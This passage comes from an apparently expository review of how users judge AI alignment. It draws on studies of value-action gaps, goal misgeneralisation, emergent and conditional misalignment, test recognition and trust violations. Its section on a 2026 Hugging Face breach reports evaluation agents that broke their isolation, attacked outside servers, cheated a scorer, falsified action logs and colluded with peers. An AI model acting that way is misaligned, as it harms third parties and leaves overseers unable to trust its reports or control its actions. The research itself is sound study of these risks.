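Correcting an agent could also fix an answer without capturing the participant's reasons for it. The agents persistently favoured a social tariff, which makes energy cheaper for people who struggle to pay. One participant opposed it, so the agent's description was changed to include a preference for other kinds of help. In the later survey, the agent opposed a proposal involving social tariffs, but the participant was neutral about it.

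Another proposed cause is the Barnum effect, the tendency to accept a general description as personal when someone presents it that way, as in a psychic reading. An agent that cares about choice and transparency would suit most people. Participants had also watched their own details go into the description, which may have made the agent's general answers seem more personal.

Participants also seemed excited when the agent agreed with them and disappointed when it didn't, so they may have remembered its successes more than its failures. Fell adds that people tend to overvalue things they helped make.

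The last cause is social desirability, or the wish to look good to oneself and others. One participant liked tying the social tariff to the time of day because it would discourage people from watching television all day. The agent answered that some households would struggle to change when they used power. The participant then said the answer had cleverly captured everything they would want. They may have preferred to sound more considerate, or they may have heard a good point and changed their mind.

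Fell inferred these causes from the interviews and did not test them separately. Limited testing is the most convincing, because it follows from the procedure and requires no assumptions about participants' psychology. It also means the high ratings may simply reflect the good answers most participants had seen their agent give by the end of the interview. The ratings would show overtrust only if participants expected equally good answers on other subjects. Most said they would be comfortable with their agent helping to manage their home energy, but before designing it they had all wanted an agent that would advise them at first and act only with permission.

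The study is too small to show how common or how large the mismatch is, and Fell warns against using its figures to estimate either. It also tested only one model, on one subject that most participants had thought little about. Fell notes that other researchers have found similar uniformity in many models, so this result probably isn't unique to GPT-5.

### Which answer counts as the right one

People with no settled view on a subject may answer the same question differently from day to day. Fell therefore warns that the later survey isn't a stable standard for judging participants' ratings, and he declines to say that perceived alignment was high while "real" alignment was lower. He relies instead on the pattern across all the agents, which no participant could have seen from a single agent.

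Researchers can partly allow for inconsistent answers by asking people some of the questions twice. Someone who gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90 per cent of the time will give the same answer twice only 82 per cent of the time. An agent that always gave that person's usual answer would match them 90 per cent of the time, so a real agent that matches them 70 per cent of the time is 20 points short of the best possible score, rather than 30 points short of perfect agreement. Fell did not repeat the new scenarios, so some of the mismatch may come from people's own inconsistency. But inconsistency is unlikely to explain why the agents never chose "neither", or why they all leaned the same way on car charging. Yun and colleagues also found consistent errors, with their AI tending to overestimate how much participants valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued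 tradition.

Asking people the same question twice won't help if the system changes their usual answer. Some of Fell's participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and adopted it. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), which returns to the month-long chatbot study, reports that the AI reshaped how participants saw themselves. This change may be good for people. One man who had objected to automated control of his appliances realised, after reading his agent's answer, that he actually objected to control by a third party. But if people move towards an agent's position, its match rate rises even though it is no better at predicting what they would have said on their own. Researchers should therefore record people's answers before showing them the agent's.

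They also have to decide whether to score decisions or reasons. One of Fell's participants opposed a proposal because, without fail-safes, a sick child might not be able to keep warm. The agent supported it but wanted strong safeguards. The two disagreed on the decision but had much the same concern. Park and colleagues drew the same distinction between advisers who share a person's decision and advisers who share their reasons. Raising the right concern may be enough for an agent that only gives advice, but an agent that can accept the proposal on someone's behalf also has to get the decision right.

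### What models say they value and what they choose

To avoid relying on people's changeable opinions, some researchers ask a model what it values, then score its choices against its answer. This is relevant to trust because users can ask an assistant the same question and may believe the answer.

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compares 24 models' ratings of their own altruism with the choices they made. Each model rated its agreement with 15 statements from 1 to 7, such as that it usually encourages users to do small favours that greatly help someone else. It also had to advise a friend on 17 choices, such as whether to keep $100 or donate all of it, and could answer only "A" or "B". The models' ratings averaged 77.5 per cent of the way up the scale, but they chose the altruistic option 65.6 per cent of the time. Andric treats the 11.9 percentage point difference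 as the average amount by which models overstate their altruism. The models varied widely. Grok 4 Fast scored 89 per cent on the ratings and 56 per cent on the choices, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81 and 85 per cent.

The 11.9-point gap is less meaningful than it looks because it compares a level of agreement with how often models chose altruistically. The average rating was 5.65 out of 7, which becomes 77.5 per cent if 1 counts as zero and 7 as 100. But a model that somewhat agrees that it encourages generosity has not predicted that it will recommend the generous option in 77.5 per cent of cases. An average rating of 4.94 would have eliminated the gap, but there is no reason to treat 4.94 as the correct rating for a model that chooses altruistically about two thirds of the time. The correlation between ratings and choices avoids this problem. It was 0.36, which suggests that models with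 higher ratings may also choose more altruistically, but 24 models are too few to rule out no relationship.

It is also doubtful that the choices measure values. In one scenario, the friend must decide whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and a caring adviser might well recommend waiting. Donating the whole $100 is generous, but it may be poor advice for someone short of money. In a pilot version that included a balanced option, every model chose it every time. Andric removed it to make the models commit, and acknowledges that advising a friend is different from making a sacrifice oneself. The test does show that a model's description of itself doesn't reliably predict which option it will pick, but more altruistic choices don't necessarily mean better alignment.

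ValueActionLens, from *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025), covers many more values. It combines 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work and religion, into 132 settings. For each of 56 values in each setting, a language model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. Seven models then stated whether they agreed with the value and, in a separate task, chose between the two actions. Their choices contradicted their statements in 14 to 19 per cent of cases.

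Shen and colleagues call the gaps substantial, partly because the models also had low F1 scores, averaging between about 0.18 and 0.56. As used here, the F1 score doesn't count cases in which a model accepted a value in both tasks, which made up most of the matches. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance alone would have produced contradictions in 22 to 29 per cent of cases. Most of the models were therefore clearly more consistent than chance, though far from reliable. GPT-3.5-turbo did only slightly better than chance, mostly because it rejected values in its statements and then chose actions that expressed them.

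Some of these contradictions are also debatable. In a setting about religion in the United States, one model agreed with loyalty but chose to publicly criticise members of its religious group when it disagreed with them. The description of that action contrasted it with giving them "unwavering support" in every instance. Many people who value loyalty would make the same choice because they also value honesty. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a choice between two options may oversimplify how values guide decisions.

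In both tests, the "action" was a choice between written options, so the models were not acting on anyone's behalf. Neither test measured what users believed. A mismatch between a model's statements and its choices contributes to the gap between perceived and actual alignment only if users believe the statements.

### Errors that readers miss

Explanations are another kind of evidence that users may accept too easily. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by planting errors in some of the AI explanations it showed to 800 American crowdworkers. Each person saw a picture and a short description of a moral situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about it, and its verdict. The flawed reasoning left out an important step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail. The verdict either agreed or disagreed with the majority human judgement. Participants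 said whether the reasoning contained an error and how much they agreed with the verdict. They also rated from 1 to 7 whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements without human review.

| Error in the reasoning | Reported an error (majority verdict) | Reported an error (minority verdict) | Average trust (majority verdict) | Average trust (minority verdict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
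| None | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice. The email refusing the thesis extension had a similar fault. It cited the academic's rules correctly but left out how severe the emergency was. Confident wording also made errors harder to spot. Across all the reasoning with the majority verdict, it reduced the share of participants who reported an error from 38 to 31 per cent, while trust barely changed.

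Participants' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the verdict (correlation 0.82). More than a quarter of those who saw sound reasoning for a minority verdict reported an error that wasn't there. Some people therefore seem to have judged whether the reasoning contained errors by whether they liked the conclusion.

An appendix to the paper reports how often people missed an error and still showed high trust or reliance. For missing steps, this happened in 42 per cent of cases with a majority verdict and 35 per cent with a minority one, compared with 9 to 14 per cent for the other errors. These figures may be unreliable, because the margins of error reported for missing steps would require about 250 people in each group, and the experiment's target was 100.

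The definition of misplaced trust is also broad, covering anyone who missed the error and gave at least 5 out of 7 for either trust or agreement with the verdict. It includes someone who agrees that a cruel act is wrong but doesn't notice that the AI skipped a step in explaining why, even though that person is right about the act and may not trust the AI at all. Park and colleagues also accept that some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. The experiment is good evidence that people check reasoning less carefully when they like its conclusion, but weaker evidence that two fifths of them trust an AI too much.

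Knowing what to look for may help. When the researchers asked an AI judge only whether the reasoning contained an error, it caught 31 per cent of the missing steps. When they also gave it definitions of the three kinds of error, it caught 79 per cent, without raising more false alarms than before. They did not test this with people. Users of a real assistant would face a harder task, because they don't know in advance which considerations it is likely to leave out.

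### Measuring the size of the gap

None of these figures measures how much users overestimate an assistant's alignment. Andric's 11.9-point figure compares a model's ratings of itself with its choices, and the 35 to 42 per cent is the share of people who missed an error. Fell had people rate their own agents and then tested those agents on new questions, but his study was too small to estimate the gap, and it measured the ratings and the test results in different units.

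A larger study could compare perceived with actual alignment by asking people to forecast how often their agent will match them, then counting the matches on new questions. If the true match rate is 80 per cent, measuring it to within five percentage points takes about 250 independent answers. Researchers could collect these from many people to estimate the average gap, but a short survey would tell them little about any one agent. On a five-question survey, an agent that matches its person 60 per cent of the time has about an 8 per cent chance of matching on every question, and one that matches 90 per cent of the time has only a 59 per cent chance.

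A small average gap could also hide the failures that matter most. In the earlier example of an assistant that answers email, delegating was worthwhile only if the assistant behaved well at least 99.0 per cent of the time. Even 300 tests without a failure would barely establish that, since an assistant that fails on 1 per cent of emails has about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. The result would also apply only to emails like those in the test, which might not include any family emergencies.

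## Why past good behaviour may not carry over to new situations

The academic's past refusals could have come from either of two sets of priorities that differ only in a serious emergency, and so could the assistant's. A rigid assistant would never set the rules aside, while a flexible one would do so for a student in real trouble, but both send the same refusals as long as every excuse is ordinary.

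More emails of the same kind don't help the academic tell whether the assistant is flexible or rigid. Suppose the academic starts out 80 per cent confident that it is flexible, which makes the odds 4 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the probability that a flexible assistant would have sent the replies the academic has read, divided by the probability that a rigid one would have. If both would have sent the same replies, this ratio is 1, and the odds are still 4 to 1 after 300 faultless emails. Now suppose a student writes in an emergency, which a flexible assistant would handle well 90 per cent of the time and a rigid one 10 per cent. A good reply multiplies the odds by 9, which raises them to 36 to 1, or about 97 per cent.

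### What 300 clean interactions establish

A simpler method is to ignore the assistant's aims and count its failures. In the earlier email example, an assistant that failed 1 per cent of the time had about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 tests. If failures are independent, a user who has seen 300 uses without a failure can therefore put a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1 per cent on the failure rate.

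The bound holds only if the mix of situations stays the same. Suppose a dangerous kind of situation arises once in 1,000 uses and the assistant always gets it wrong. The chance that the user never meets it in 300 uses is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74 per cent. The overall failure rate is only 0.1 per cent, well inside the bound. But if the user moves the assistant to work in which one case in ten is dangerous, it will fail 10 per cent of the time, even though the assistant hasn't changed. The user would have needed about 3,000 earlier uses to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting the situation at least once.

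Other people's experience can partly fill this gap. Among 1,000 users with 300 uses each, about 260 will have met the dangerous situation, so a developer who collects their complaints could learn of it long before most users do. This works only if those users recognise the failure, and customers of the booking assistant that favours paying hotels would not.

Trust can also change which tasks users give the assistant. An academic who is pleased with how it handles routine mail may start giving it harder mail. The academic's trust is then based on easier cases than the ones the assistant now handles.

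### How people extend what they have seen

People see only some of a system's behaviour and guess the rest from that. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

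For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. When expectations did change, a small language model could learn the pattern from the wording of the questions. It predicted that people would revise their view 46 per cent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. People also seemed to assume that a system that fails at something easy will fail at something hard, as a person usually would.

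Language models can get an easy question wrong after getting a harder one right. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly answered that Hume based morality on sympathy. It then answered incorrectly when asked which act was clearly immoral, stabbing someone or taking away a son's games because he had skipped school. People who saw the correct answer about Hume had become more confident that the model would get the second question right.

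Users' guesses about what a system can do can make a better system perform worse in practice. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If users give the weaker model only arithmetic, it gets every question right. If they assume the stronger model can do all mathematics and divide their questions equally among the three subjects, it gets a third of the questions wrong.

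The evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. The researchers combined eight models' actual answers with their model of people's expectations, then scored how well the two matched. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, at 0.569. It had the worst score when errors were penalised most heavily, which corresponds to a user who wants 99 per cent confidence before handing over a question. But those scores ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a much less capable model, and they were based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, so chance may explain some of the difference.

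The score also averages expectations over all the sampled questions, including those a cautious user would never give a model. The paper claims that more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, but the score therefore supports only a narrower claim. The high-stakes score mostly reflects how much people doubted a model on the questions it got wrong, and they doubted all eight models too little.

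All eight models are now old, and Vafa and colleagues expect people's guesses to change as they learn more about what these systems can do. The study also used questions with correct answers, so it concerns competence rather than values. Judging a system's values from its behaviour is probably harder, because a user can check a sum but may never learn which hotels an assistant passed over.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

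People predict how a system will behave in new situations from how it has behaved so far, but its behaviour there depends on what it learned in training. In the standard example of how this goes wrong, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

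The reward was specified correctly, since the agent earned it only for reaching the coin. But the coin was at the far end of every training level, so heading for the coin and heading for the far end earned the same reward. Levels with the coin elsewhere would have distinguished the two goals, just as an emergency distinguishes the flexible assistant from the rigid one.

Nobody could have seen the problem by watching the agent on the training levels. On the new levels, it was still skilled but no longer pursued the aim it had appeared to have. This distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from ordinary incompetence. An agent that had also lost its skill would have run into the first obstacle and done nothing worse. "Goal" here means the outcome that the agent's behaviour keeps producing when circumstances change, and does not imply that a small game-playing program wants anything.

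### When narrow training changes conduct elsewhere

The CoinRun agent stayed the same while its surroundings changed, but commercial models can themselves change when developers or customers fine-tune them, that is, train them further on a narrower set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can affect behaviour unrelated to the subject of the examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave some malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

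*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that, in the original study, models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code written for educational purposes. So the flawed code seemed to matter less than what it implied about an assistant that would write it without being asked. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists three kinds of explanation: fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona already latent in the model, the model picks up the intent that the examples imply, or something in the training process itself is responsible.

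The effect is also hard to measure. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that about 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected because the answers were interesting, compared with 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Domingues and colleagues add that rates depend on which model judges the answers and where researchers set the cutoff, and that a model that has merely become less capable can look misaligned. They built a benchmark that scores eight kinds of misconduct separately, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

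Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 openly available models on secure or insecure code, with two runs of each. Insecure code made only two models significantly more misaligned in both runs, and three more in one run. The two affected in both runs were very large. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, was given a sentence to complete about what it would do to someone who betrayed its trust. The version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

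Most models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned in other ways. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided significant misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of the new skill. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the problem is an avoidable result of overtraining. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried a related approach, varying the learning schedule for one narrow task, but found no strong run that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned.

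The subject of the training data also matters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Fine-tuning on insecure code had affected the similar Llama-3.1-70B on only one run.

### Misconduct that appears only in some contexts

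Stopping early is a good remedy if the tests can detect the problem, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* how tests can miss it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. It also behaved well every time a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were on a fishing trip instead.

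The researchers also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversation. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. The rate was 25 per cent when it was instructed to answer in a template that looked like code. For GPT-4.1, the figures were at most 2.1 per cent and 43.3 per cent. After further training on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, models looked aligned on the standard questions but still misbehaved when given code-like prompts.

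One of the original control groups, trained on the educational insecure code, had seemed safe, but GPT-4.1 showed significant misalignment after the same training when questions contained cues from it. Schreiber and Goldstein's remedy, stopping training early, has a similar weakness. The early-stopped version of one of their two consistently affected models had seemed safe, but it behaved much like the fully trained version when they used adversarial prompts.

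These experiments are small and artificial, as Dubiński and colleagues say, and companies don't deliberately train their assistants on recipes for poisonous fish. But real training data probably contains some bad examples among many good ones, and users would have no reason to suspect the contexts that trigger similar behaviour. Someone might get good answers in ordinary conversation for months, then get bad ones when asking for the same kind of advice inside a coding tool.

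Asking a model about itself is only partly useful. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) made three sizes of GPT-4.1 harmful by training them on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained them again on the correct answers. They scored the worst of ten answers to each provocative prompt and had the models rate their own harmfulness.

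| Average across three models (0 to 1) | After wrong answers | After correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of the worst answers | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Choice of harmful options in hypothetical cases | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| The model's rating of its own harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 |

The self-ratings changed in the right direction, and across all the models in the study they correlated well with harmfulness. But retraining improved the self-ratings more than it improved behaviour, mainly in the two smaller models. A user who relied on those models' self-ratings would have overestimated how much the models' behaviour had improved.

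### When a model recognises a test

Developers test models partly to learn how they behave in situations that users haven't encountered. The results apply to those situations only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it would elsewhere. If a model can recognise a test and behaves better when it does, good results may show only how it behaves during tests.

The earlier calculation also applies, with a small change, to a model that recognises some tests. Suppose it recognises a proportion *r* of them and always behaves well in those, but fails at its true rate, *f*, in the rest. Testers then observe a failure rate of (1 − *r*)*f*. After 300 clean tests, they can still say with 95 per cent confidence that this observed rate is below about 1 per cent. But if the model recognises 90 per cent of the tests, the true rate could be as high as 10 per cent. If it recognises 99 per cent, the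 true rate could be as high as 99 per cent.

More tests of the same kind would tighten the bound, but slowly. With *r* at 0.9, testers would need about 3,000 clean tests to learn as much as 300 would show about a model that couldn't tell the difference. They would also have to know *r*, which is difficult to measure because a model can notice the difference without mentioning it.

The experiments on conditional misalignment show that behaviour can depend strongly on a cue. A tester who put only the standard questions to GPT-4.1 would have underestimated its misconduct in code-like contexts by a factor of about twenty. The cue was a resemblance to training data, so the effect could occur without the model detecting a test. Vaugrante and colleagues cite earlier work closer to test detection, in which models behaved as expected under surveillance and differently when unmonitored. Neither result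 gives a value of *r* for the assistants people use now.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. If it has learned to seek high scores, it may look for ways to get them without doing the task. OpenAI's agents did this on a large scale in the summer of 2026.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. Each agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a target program and retrieve a piece of hidden data as proof. OpenAI had designed the tests to keep agents from accessing the internet or one another.

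*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

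The trouble began with 198 of the test's 898 tasks, which may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had solved any of them before the incident, and they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden data without breaking into anything. Some had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the data, but OpenAI's version made no such check. Much of what the agents did next was an attempt to make a successful cheat look legitimate, which did not improve their scores.

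Early reports gave a simpler motive. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the models were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass. METR later analysed the written reasoning of 100 agents that had joined the attack at its busiest. Of these, 97 mentioned learning about the scorer or gaining access to it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of other attempts. METR put the scorer first for about 60 per cent of the agents and solutions first for about 30 per cent.

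Many of these agents already had the answer and were trying to appear to have earned it. That differs from cheating on the task by looking up the answer, and the difference matters for trust. METR found that at least 20 per cent of agents were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent had falsified some entries, apparently always as small trials. They reasoned about fooling an automated scorer and rarely about deceiving people. Still, anyone who judged the agents by those records would have been relying on evidence that the agents were learning to change.

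These findings about motive are provisional. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, did most of the reading. The investigators did not have time to check its classification of motives carefully and could not rule out that it had misled them.

It is clearer that many agents had the information to know better. They often noted in their reasoning that the attack fell outside their task. One agent noted this about its own actions, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few declined to take part. Another agent vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would be improper, but the hacking continued. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none had tried.

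OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which some agents could delegate work to others on the same task. This resembles goal misgeneralisation, because the agents learned to cooperate where it was allowed and continued where it was not. The cheating seems to have had a different origin. OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools during one training run, and that the training then reinforced this behaviour. Developers call this reward hacking, in which training rewards a shortcut. It differs from the CoinRun case, where the agent learned the wrong goal even though training rewarded the right one.

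There had been warning signs before the breach. An agent left a note for others during training on 12 May, and later that month an internal team noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security incident in early July were unaware of the significance of these findings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs or failed to act on them. In this case, past behaviour did carry over, but the people relying on the agents' isolation hadn't seen the relevant parts of it.

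Most of the agents ran on an internal research model, but METR attributes about 5 per cent of them to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. Customers used it with safeguards that OpenAI had left off for the tests. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked other systems during the same kind of test, and found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI designed that evaluation itself, after the event. If the figure is roughly right, customers' good experiences were sound evidence about the product they were using, but not about how the same model would behave without safeguards.

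### When good conduct does carry over

Good conduct does often generalise, and some of the best evidence for this comes from the same research on misalignment. Seven of the 12 open models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study showed no significant effect on either run. Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts as their misaligned models, but with good answers, and the control models hardly became more misaligned. GPT-4o still answered most questions acceptably after the original insecure-code training.

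The effects of good training can also spread to unrelated subjects. Vaugrante and colleagues used 800 correct trivia answers to repair their models. The trivia contained no lessons about crime, insults or stereotypes, yet training on it reduced the harmfulness of the full-sized GPT-4.1's worst answers on such subjects from 0.80 to 0.18. The repair was less effective in the smaller models, and one of them became slightly more harmful after retraining on secure code. Still, if narrow bad examples can make a model behave worse on other subjects, it is plausible that the much larger number of good examples in ordinary training improves its behaviour there too.

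A model's good record is less reassuring after the model has been fine-tuned. In Schreiber and Goldstein, the models that started out best aligned deteriorated most after training on insecure code. This suggests that users should treat an updated model as partly new, even if its name and manner stay the same. It does not show that well-behaved models are more fragile, because models with high scores have more room to decline and the pattern may reflect sensitivity to any fine-tuning.

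Extrapolating from past behaviour is most reasonable when the same version of the system is doing the same mix of work, with the same instructions, tools and safeguards. The 1 per cent bound can then be taken at face value. Extrapolating is also reasonable when the new situation differs only in ways that wouldn't reveal which of several plausible aims the system has. An assistant that has handled essay extensions well will probably handle extensions for lab reports well too, because either a rigid or a flexible assistant would treat both kinds of request the same way. A new topic can therefore be less risky than a familiar topic that involves an unfamiliar conflict.

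A varied record is better evidence about new situations than a long one. The most informative cases are those in which a system with a worse aim would have behaved differently, such as an impossible task that it could have pretended to finish, or a booking in which the best hotel paid no commission. These cases count only if the user would have noticed the wrong choice. The existing record is good enough for the next week of routine mail, but no amount of routine mail can put an upper bound on the assistant's failure rate in emergencies. Thirty emergencies handled well would put that bound at about 10 per cent, but if emergencies make up one email in 1,000, the academic would have to let the assistant answer about 30,000 emails to see that many.

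## How trust changes after an aligned-seeming system misbehaves

An academic might return from leave to find that their AI assistant had refused a student's thesis extension, which the academic would have granted. The assistant had answered every earlier message much as the academic would have, so the academic expected it to continue doing so. Behaviour that breaks a user's expectation is a trust violation. It is a performance violation if the system lacked the ability to do what the user expected, and a moral violation if it lacked the integrity to do it.

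To know what to expect next, the academic has to work out why the assistant refused. If it overlooked the sentence about the family emergency, that would be a reason to check its replies to long messages, but not to stop it from arranging meetings. If it noticed the emergency and put the rule first anyway, the same priorities would have shaped every reply it had sent, including those the academic liked, and would also affect how it ranked applicants or answered a complaint. A breach of values therefore casts doubt on everything the system does, not only on a particular ability, as a mistake would. Depending on the reason for the refusal, the academic might take back all the mail, only the mail from students, or none of it.

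### One explosion, two explanations

In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) tested how much the stated cause of a trust violation matters by keeping the violation the same and changing the explanation. Their 44 participants, mostly Dutch students, played scouts in a military computer game. Each followed a partner that could detect explosives, which was a robot for half of them and a human soldier for the other half. An experimenter controlled both.

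Each participant played two missions, and in both, an explosion went off harmlessly a few metres ahead. In one mission, the partner then admitted to giving bad advice because its sensor was too weak. In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Participants rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 at three points.

| Explanation | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
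|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sensor | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Chose the quickest route | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Before they heard any explanation, participants mainly doubted the partner's ability. Learning that a weak sensor was responsible restored their belief in its good intentions almost completely. Learning that the partner had made a deliberate choice did not change their belief in its integrity and further lowered their belief in its benevolence, even though the partner had gained nothing by the choice. It was pursuing one of the team's own aims, since the mission briefing had asked for speed as well as thoroughness.

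Only the explanation about the sensor admitted a failure, so some of its effect may have come from the admission rather than the cause it gave. Every group heard an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from walking on without another explosion. Neither point easily explains why perceived benevolence fell after one explanation and rose after the other. But participants were not reliably less willing to go on another mission with the partner that chose speed, so the experiment doesn't show that the loss of trust would have changed how much they relied on it.

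Participants could at least accept the partner's explanation of the cause, while the academic has only the email and the assistant's account of it. Even with the agents' written reasoning, investigators of the Hugging Face breach reached only provisional conclusions about motive.

### Why one bad act can outweigh many good ones

People seem to give bad acts more weight than good ones when they judge someone's integrity, but give good acts more weight when they judge ability. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (Khavas, Perkins and colleagues, 2021) draws on this finding by the psychologists Skowronski and Carlston.

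It can be reasonable to give more weight to bad behaviour when judging honesty, but more weight to success when judging ability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest person returns a lost wallet 99 per cent of the time and a dishonest one 80 per cent, perhaps because someone might be watching. Seeing a person return a wallet multiplies the odds that they are honest by only about 1.2, while seeing them keep it divides those odds by 20. Now suppose a good mathematician solves a hard problem half the time and a poor one 2 per cent of the time. Seeing a person solve it multiplies the odds that they are good at mathematics by 25, while seeing them fail only roughly halves those odds.

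The academic's position resembles the wallet case. On the figures used earlier, the academic was 80 per cent confident after seeing ordinary replies that the assistant was flexible enough to set the rules aside in an emergency. A single bad reply to an emergency would lower that confidence to about 31 per cent.

It is less clear whether people's habits of judgement suit language models. A model can solve a hard problem and then fail an easy one, so one impressive answer is weaker evidence of general ability than it would be from a person. A bad answer may also depend on a cue in the prompt, as in the experiments on conditional misalignment, and be a poor guide to how the model behaves without that cue. But a fault in one user's assistant is evidence about every copy of the same model, whereas one employee's dishonesty is only slight evidence about other employees.

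### Matching moral and performance violations

To compare performance and moral violations fairly, a study has to make them equally harmful. Khavas and colleagues designed an online game to do this. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Khavas and Robinette, 2022) describes the game and a planned successor. A player and a robot search for hidden targets over ten rounds. A gold star adds 100 points to the team's score, and a red circle subtracts 100. A pink triangle also subtracts 100 from the team's score but adds 100 to the collector's individual score. The robot commits a performance violation if it collects circles and a moral violation if it collects triangles.

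In each round, the player decides whether to accept the robot's score before learning what it collected. This decision measures reliance, and a questionnaire at the end measures trust. About 100 people played, for $4 each. The 2021 paper describes the design without results. The 2022 paper reports that people reacted differently to the two violations and that the moral one had a significant effect on trust in preliminary results, but it gives no figures. The researchers had not yet run the follow-up, in which players collect objects such as fire extinguishers in a realistic 3D office. The two papers therefore offer a useful design but little evidence about which violation does more harm.

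A game score is also a doubtful stand-in for a moral breach. A player who sees a robot collecting triangles may decide that it is selfish, that someone programmed it to maximise the wrong number, or that it can't tell a triangle from a star. Trivedi and colleagues noticed that players had to remember what each shape was worth, so they could easily have put the robot's behaviour down to confusion. Kox and colleagues object more generally to experiments with selfish robots, since robots aren't greedy, and argue that a considered decision that disadvantages someone is a more realistic violation. The refused extension fits their description, since the assistant gained nothing from it. The booking assistant that steers customers to paying hotels is rather like the robot that collects triangles, but its developer gets the benefit.

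In *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), people worked online with a robot that repeatedly committed either moral or performance violations. Moral violations damaged moral trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again more than performance violations did.

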